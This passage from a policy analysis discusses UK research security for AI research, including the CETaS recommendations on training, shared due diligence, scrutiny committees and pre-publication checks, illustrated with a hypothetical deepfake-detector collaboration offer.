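The government's main recent effort has been to attract researchers from overseas. Its Global Talent Fund was meant to take advantage of cuts to American science, but by June 2026 only 18 researchers had been announced in new roles. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told the Commons that this was "not going to move any dials" (reproduced in Beyond the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026). One reason was that the fund does not address the large upfront costs researchers face. The fund also covers more than AI and does nothing directly to retain people already in Britain, so even where it works, it meets little of what CETaS asked for.

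Dunning told MPs that, in the most recent year's data, Chinese nationals outnumbered British nationals for the first time among science and engineering postgraduates at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, University College London and Edinburgh. Dunning did not treat these students as spies, and the Labour MP Sarah Edwards warned against assuming they are linked to the Chinese state. But British laboratories rely heavily on people who may well build their careers elsewhere, and Dunning said better data on where they go would be very useful.

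Moore said Britain can also lose the benefit of its research when the government blocks a Chinese investment. Some universities then find no British investor to take over, and the work "gets left on the shelf". Moore wanted ministers to consider funding such projects themselves. This would cost more than giving advice, but it might also give the researchers a reason to stay.

### The missing Research Security Strategy

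Many of these requests need several departments to act together. Kanishka Narayan, then a DSIT minister, said in November 2025 that a Research Security Strategy would "for the first time present a single, coordinated Government view" of the subject (Parallel Parliament, *Research*, 2025). That would directly address the fragmentation Hughes and colleagues criticise. Ashdown expected the strategy to include a larger RCAT.

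The strategy was still forthcoming on 25 September 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026), and it appears not to have been published by early December. The article covers a study in which academics criticised the tougher measures already in place. Times Higher Education's *UK universities ‘driven into China’s arms’ by funding woes* (2026) reports that MPs and research managers responded to the MI5 alert a few days later by calling for still tougher measures. These conflicting demands may make the strategy harder to write.

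MPs had already asked for much of what such a strategy could contain. In July 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* called for stronger research security guidance, better information sharing between government and universities, and a cross-government plan for training scientists at home. Onwurah said the committee had a recent leak from Biobank in mind. The committee held five public sessions and received more than 50 written submissions, but it concentrated on health, quantum technology and space. Its support for the CETaS recommendations is therefore based mostly on evidence from fields other than AI.

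The government then closed DSIT, the department leading the strategy. Onwurah's committee, which had scrutinised DSIT, became the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit now covers only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee now does most of the scrutiny of RCAT's new department. Having the export control and research advice teams in one department could make it easier to give universities a single answer, but the reorganisation could also delay the strategy while officials settle into their new jobs.

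## What does the report ask of universities and publishers, and what would it cost?

Hughes and colleagues want universities to train new researchers in security, share what they know about foreign partners, and check AI research for risks before publishing it. They also want journals to take part in these checks and to insist less on work that authors can release in full. This would mostly take staff time, but some research groups would also lose partners, money or papers. Universities have started to provide the training and share information. The stricter ideas, such as making training a condition of grants and giving AI journals a common risk check, apparently remain proposals.

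In a hypothetical case, a group at a British university builds deepfake detectors, programs that estimate whether AI generated a video or voice recording. A foreign institute offers the group £400,000 over two years and proposes two of its own researchers as co-authors. They know more about synthetic voices than anyone in the group, so they could help it train its detectors on newer and harder fakes. In return, the institute wants the code as the group writes it, plus a file of every fake that the detectors have mistaken for a real recording. That file is the most sensitive thing the group has, because it shows which fakes get past the detectors. The institute's English website describes it as a civilian media laboratory, but the version in its own language mentions a contract with the country's armed forces.

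### Training for new staff and research students

Universities would have to train new staff and postgraduate research students in research security before they could receive grants, according to Cardiff University. NPSA would accredit the courses, and funders would presumably decide whether to withhold money from a university that did not provide them.

In the invented case, a PhD student who took the course last autumn might notice that the institute wants code before anyone has signed a contract, and tell the research office. But the professor negotiating the deal, who has the most power over the project, has worked at the university for 15 years and will never take the course unless the university goes further than the recommendation.

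American evidence suggests that this is a serious gap. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, found 1,793 papers published between January 2019 and July 2025 with authors at both an American institution and a laboratory that China officially designates for defence research. The papers involved 45 such laboratories. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had 88 papers, more than any other university, and most of its joint work came from one senior professor's partnership with a Chinese materials laboratory. The partnership appears to have begun before 2010, so training for new staff would have missed it.

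Stoff and colleagues expected the number of joint papers to fall in 2024 and 2025, after years of government warnings, mandatory training and new university security offices. They found only a modest drop in 2024, and 2025 was on course for a similar total. This is discouraging, but it is a weak test of training, because papers can appear years after the work began and the study did not compare researchers who had taken training with those who had not.

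Ashdown warns in a RUSI commentary that research security could become a box-ticking exercise. Many universities have put their security teams in departments that traditionally handle compliance, although judging the risks of new research takes much more than filling in forms. A university could report that everyone had completed the course while its researchers carried on as before. The American study gives this worry some support. At six of the 11 universities in a federally funded centre that leads national work on research security, researchers had co-written at least 10 papers with the Chinese defence laboratories.

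Ashdown thinks senior leaders should change the culture. Nuclear scientists already tend to understand how others could misuse their work, and they are careful about what they share and with whom. Ashdown wants more academics to think this way. A short course could encourage this but probably not achieve it alone.

Making training a condition of grants would at least get universities to provide it. In *European research security*, James, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) studied the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden for the British government, interviewing more than 85 officials, funders, university leaders and other specialists. They found that funders' demands strongly affected how institutions and individual researchers behaved, sometimes before the demands came into force. But few funders in these countries had changed their criteria as UKRI has, so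 the study is better evidence on whether institutions respond to such conditions than on whether the conditions prevent harm.

The Higher Education Research Security Association (HERSA) brings together people who work on research security in universities. Rakhmanov writes in *Shared challenges, clearer solutions* that participants at its conference knew about the laws and frameworks but struggled to apply them in their daily jobs. The course would probably help them more by giving them practice on cases like the deepfake offer than by summarising export controls again.

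HERSA and RCAT each plan to release an e-learning module. Some universities have also set up their own support. The University of Manchester's Research Security Hub, for example, offers guidance and direct access to expert teams (Thakkar, 2026, *Why research security matters more than ever*). These schemes could supply much of the material for the training CETaS wants, but they do not make that training compulsory.

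### A shared record of checks on partners

Universities often investigate the same foreign partners without knowing what others have found. Hughes and colleagues propose a central due diligence repository to document risks and decisions on AI research. ITPro names Universities UK, which represents university leaders, and UKRI as possible hosts.

Suppose another university had turned down the same institute a year earlier, after a member of staff who could read the language found the military contract. The deepfake group's research office could learn this from a repository in a few minutes, but without one it might check only the institute's English website. The repository wouldn't help if nobody had investigated the institute before, or if the institute had used a different name. The university would still decide whether to accept the offer.

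Laboratories' English names can make their defence links hard to spot. Only two of the 45 laboratories in the American study had "defence" in any English version of their names that Stoff and colleagues found. Researchers at one of the others, a radar laboratory at Xidian University, wrote a paper with a Syracuse University professor on using neural networks to track targets, which the US Air Force supported with an $800,000 grant. A 2011 photograph of the laboratory's sign shows the words "national defence" in Chinese, but the English translation underneath omits them. A useful repository would need every known name of each laboratory in Chinese and English, as well as its parent organisation.

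A university that described an institute as a military front in such a record could face a libel claim, as Sheffield Hallam did over its published research. An institute might not be able to see or correct what universities had written about it, so one office's mistake could lead universities across Britain to refuse to work with it. Entries would also become outdated as laboratories changed owners or work.

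The host could reduce these problems by accepting only dated facts with sources, covering organisations rather than individuals, and letting organisations challenge their entries. It could also require each entry to be checked again after, say, two years. This work would take staff, so the repository would save universities less money than it first appears.

UKRI would be the better-funded host and could make participation a condition of its grants, but universities might be reluctant to record an embarrassing decision where their main funder could read it. Universities UK would probably get more candid entries, but it would have less power over universities that contributed nothing.

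There is demand for something like this. Participants at a January 2026 workshop, described in techUK's *Understanding Trusted Research* (2026), wanted shared vetting to reduce duplication and make checks more consistent. HERSA is working on a UK-wide Trusted Research Hub where universities can share problems and approaches. European research funders agreed on a similar idea in Science Europe's *Research Security* (2025), which sets out plans for a repository of cases, good practices and tools. Sharing general lessons carries much less legal risk than sharing verdicts on named partners, but it would not tell the deepfake group's university about the military contract.

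### Research scrutiny committees

Under the report's recommendations, research-intensive universities would set up committees to help AI researchers assess the risks of their work, according to TechRadar. A good committee for the deepfake project would include someone who understands detectors and someone who can investigate the institute. It might conclude that the group could study synthetic voices with the institute but should not share the file of missed fakes. The institute could send a limited number of recordings to the group's server for testing. If the institute refused those terms, the committee would have good reason to be suspicious.

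The committee would miss anything the professor had emailed to the institute before the committee met. It would also only advise, so senior managers would probably decide whether to take money from an organisation with a military contract.

According to *The research security dilemma* (Walker-Munro, 2026), Germany has similar bodies, called "security ethics committees", modelled on the committees that review research on people and animals. France screens academics who work in restricted zones. In response to the fear that such rules damage research, Walker-Munro points out that both countries remain among the top 10 in a *Nature* research ranking. This is fairly weak evidence, because both have large research systems and would probably rank highly anyway.

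The workload could be heavy. The Russell Group reported in July 2024 that one of its universities had reviewed 3,160 overseas collaborations since 2021, when it began requiring researchers to notify a central team before starting an international partnership. That is roughly 1,000 a year, or 20 a week, across all subjects. The university would need a little over half a full-time specialist if each review took an hour, and four or five specialists if each took a day. A committee of busy professors could not look at every case, so staff would have to refer only the difficult ones to it, as staff at this university do with senior leaders.

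Universities may find it harder to get the expertise for security checks than the time. James and colleagues found that the French government had struggled to review international collaborations partly because its reviewers did not know enough about AI and quantum technology. Participants in the techUK workshop worried that security checks would overlap with existing reviews of ethics and integrity. A university could add security expertise to its ethics committee so that researchers don't have to fill in a second form. However, ethics reviewers may have little experience of tracing who owns a foreign laboratory.

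### Losing good partners

A common objection to such checks is that they put academics off harmless work. In September 2026, Times Higher Education covered a study that warned of a "chilling effect" on collaboration. The study came from a UKRI-funded project at the University of Manchester. According to the Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration*, the team planned to identify British academics with international links from publication records, survey a large number of them and interview some in depth. This is a sensible way to find out how academics react, but it is less good at showing whether the projects academics gave up were harmless or ones the rules should have stopped.

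Other evidence supports this. Rakhmanov heard at the HERSA conference that many researchers think the rules prevent them from studying certain topics or from working internationally at all, and regards this as a misconception. In James and colleagues' interviews, institutions complained that security services gave them too little information to judge risks, which may have made them overcautious. Universities' most common worry was damage to their reputation, which could give their committees a reason to refuse anything that might attract bad publicity.

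The best reply is that clearer checks could reduce the chilling effect on research. King's College London's *The China question revisited* warns that a lack of clarity about how to deal with China may make universities too risk-averse. The professor would have more freedom if a committee told the deepfake group exactly what it could share than if the group got a vague warning about foreign partners, but only if the committee answered quickly.

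Checks can also be discriminatory. Suppose a researcher in the British group comes from the same country as the institute. A careless committee might treat that researcher as a risk, even though they had no connection with the institute and it was the professor who wanted to send the file. It would be fairer to ask everyone on the project the same questions about funding, employment and access to sensitive material.

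Canada's rules are based on organisations rather than nationality, which can prevent formal discrimination. According to Walker-Munro, they can bar federal funding for work on sensitive technologies with any of 103 named research organisations. But 88 of these are universities in China, Iran and Russia, so researchers from those countries will still be affected much more than others.

Walker-Munro also warns that some foreign partners are far more advanced, so cutting ties could leave a country behind. Without the institute's newest voices, the deepfake group's detector may get worse at catching the fakes that people actually encounter. Stoff and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated that the United States benefits from working with Chinese defence laboratories. Most of these partnerships are informal, so the government often does not know they exist and has no systematic way to learn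 from them. This is a good argument against trusting vague promises of mutual benefit, but it is weaker for civilian partners and for a group that can say exactly what it expects to gain.

### Checks before publication

Hughes and colleagues want universities to assess the risks of AI research before they publish it. According to DIGIT, they also want major journals and publishing houses to standardise these assessments. As part of the ethics review, authors would consider how others could misuse the paper, its code or its data.

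The deepfake group could publish its method and accuracy figures but withhold the file of missed fakes and perhaps the trained detector. It could share these with other researchers who asked, after checking who they were. The drawback is that outsiders would find it harder to test the group's claims, and a detector that nobody else can test may have faults that its makers have missed.

A check at the journal would often come too late, because AI researchers commonly post a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read, before a journal has reviewed it. If a research group posted its code with the preprint in March, an editor who raised concerns in September could do very little about it. Many AI researchers also publish mainly at conferences, which a scheme limited to journals would not cover.

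The university could avoid this by checking the work itself before the group posts anything. But ethics committees usually focus on harm to the people researchers study, and a project that uses public recordings might never reach one. The university would have to widen the committee's job or require a short security assessment for every AI paper that comes with code or data. The group would also need a written agreement with its foreign co-authors on what can be released, because the co-authors could post the code themselves.

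Even a well-timed check covers only what the group publishes. Stoff and colleagues argue that papers leave out much of the raw data, technique and practical experience behind them, and that this is why foreign laboratories seek collaborations rather than just read the results. By the time the deepfake group submits its article, the institute's researchers may have spent two years learning how the detector works. The same point weakens the argument that stolen research would soon be published anyway.

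### Journals and research that cannot be fully public

Finally, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Hughes and colleagues want government, academia and journals to reduce the bias towards publishing publicly available research. Otherwise, editors may reject papers from groups that follow security advice and withhold their data.

An editor could let the deepfake group keep its file of missed fakes private if an independent reviewer could run the detector on those fakes in a secure setting and confirm the accuracy figures without receiving a copy. This would take more work than downloading a public dataset, and journals already depend on reviewers' goodwill. Some researchers might also cite security to hide weak results, so editors would need to ask for a specific reason and still insist on the test.

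Editors would decide, and the British government has little influence over editors abroad. Universities also have their own reasons to prefer open work. Participants in the techUK workshop said that the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps determine universities' research funding, could reward openness and collaboration at the expense of caution. Changing the assessment might therefore help the deepfake group as much as persuading a journal would, and the government has more control over it.

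### Universities with fewer resources

If the deepfake group's university turns the institute down, the institute can make the same offer to a university with weaker checks. James and colleagues found that none of the seven countries they studied had established research security practices across its whole research system. Most had a core of well-prepared institutions, but others, often smaller, were less prepared, and some of these found the costs prohibitive. This is one reason to take seriously the argument in Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026) for "a more systemic approach to research security".

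Limiting scrutiny committees to research-intensive universities keeps the cost down, but a smaller university may have one excellent AI group, and extra money would not automatically reach it. Moore explains in *Universities need additional support to protect international collaborations from espionage threats* that Canada's research security fund distributes grants in proportion to how much research a university does. A British fund on the same model would give the most money to the universities that are most likely to have specialist security staff already.

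Rakhmanov was impressed to see experienced universities at the HERSA conference offering their materials to smaller ones. This is cheap and saves each university from writing its own forms and guidance. But finding a military contract on a foreign-language website takes more than a template. Several small universities could share a specialist who can do this, which would probably protect them better than each setting up its own committee.
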